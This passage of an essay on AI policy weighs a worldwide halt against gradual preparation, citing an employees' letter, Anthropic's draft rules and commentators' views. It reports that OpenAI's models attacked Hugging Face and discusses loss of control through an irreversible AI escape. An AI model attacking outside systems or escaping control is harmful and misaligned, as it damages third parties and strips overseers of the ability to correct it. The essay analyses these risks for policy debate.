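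The example assumes that the careful company is much safer than the careless one, which Yudkowsky and Soares would deny. If the careful company would lose control 95% of the time and the careless one 97% of the time, it hardly matters which is first. A pause by one company alone would then do little harm, but it would also do little good unless it led others to stop. People who accept these figures therefore have a strong reason to want a worldwide halt.

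Companies may not be able to arrange a joint slowdown by themselves. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, mentioned antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. A government could give them legal permission, but that wouldn't bind companies in other countries. A worldwide halt would delay new medicines, and an authority strong enough to enforce it could abuse its power.

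### Whether stronger rules have to come later

Supporters of preparation reply that governments can't use strong powers well without the information and staff that preparation provides. Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to argue a technical case in court, and pacing would require reliable figures on how much research each company had automated. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, another signatory, wants stronger domestic transparency first, though he doubts that transparency alone would solve an international race.

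The reply is weaker against a proposal for a simple halt. To limit the size of every training run, officials would need to know where the chips were and how companies were using them, but not what each model could do. Preparation can also become an excuse for delay if nobody says what evidence would justify action.

Public and political support may also depend on clearer evidence. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and the employees' letter appeared a week later. The attack changed some minds, though it can't be the whole explanation, since Anthropic had made its own appeal in June. Mowshowitz writes that before the attack he would have called it premature to force companies to slow down. Burnham found it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had risen in importance since he became prime minister in July.

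But support from experts doesn't guarantee action. One reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter compared the signatories to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons but had little political influence, even though they had built the technology. Waiting for evidence that convinces everyone is especially risky with loss of control, because that evidence might be an escape that nobody can reverse. Legislators could reduce this risk by starting now to draft and debate a power to stop a model, even while they disagree about when they would use it.
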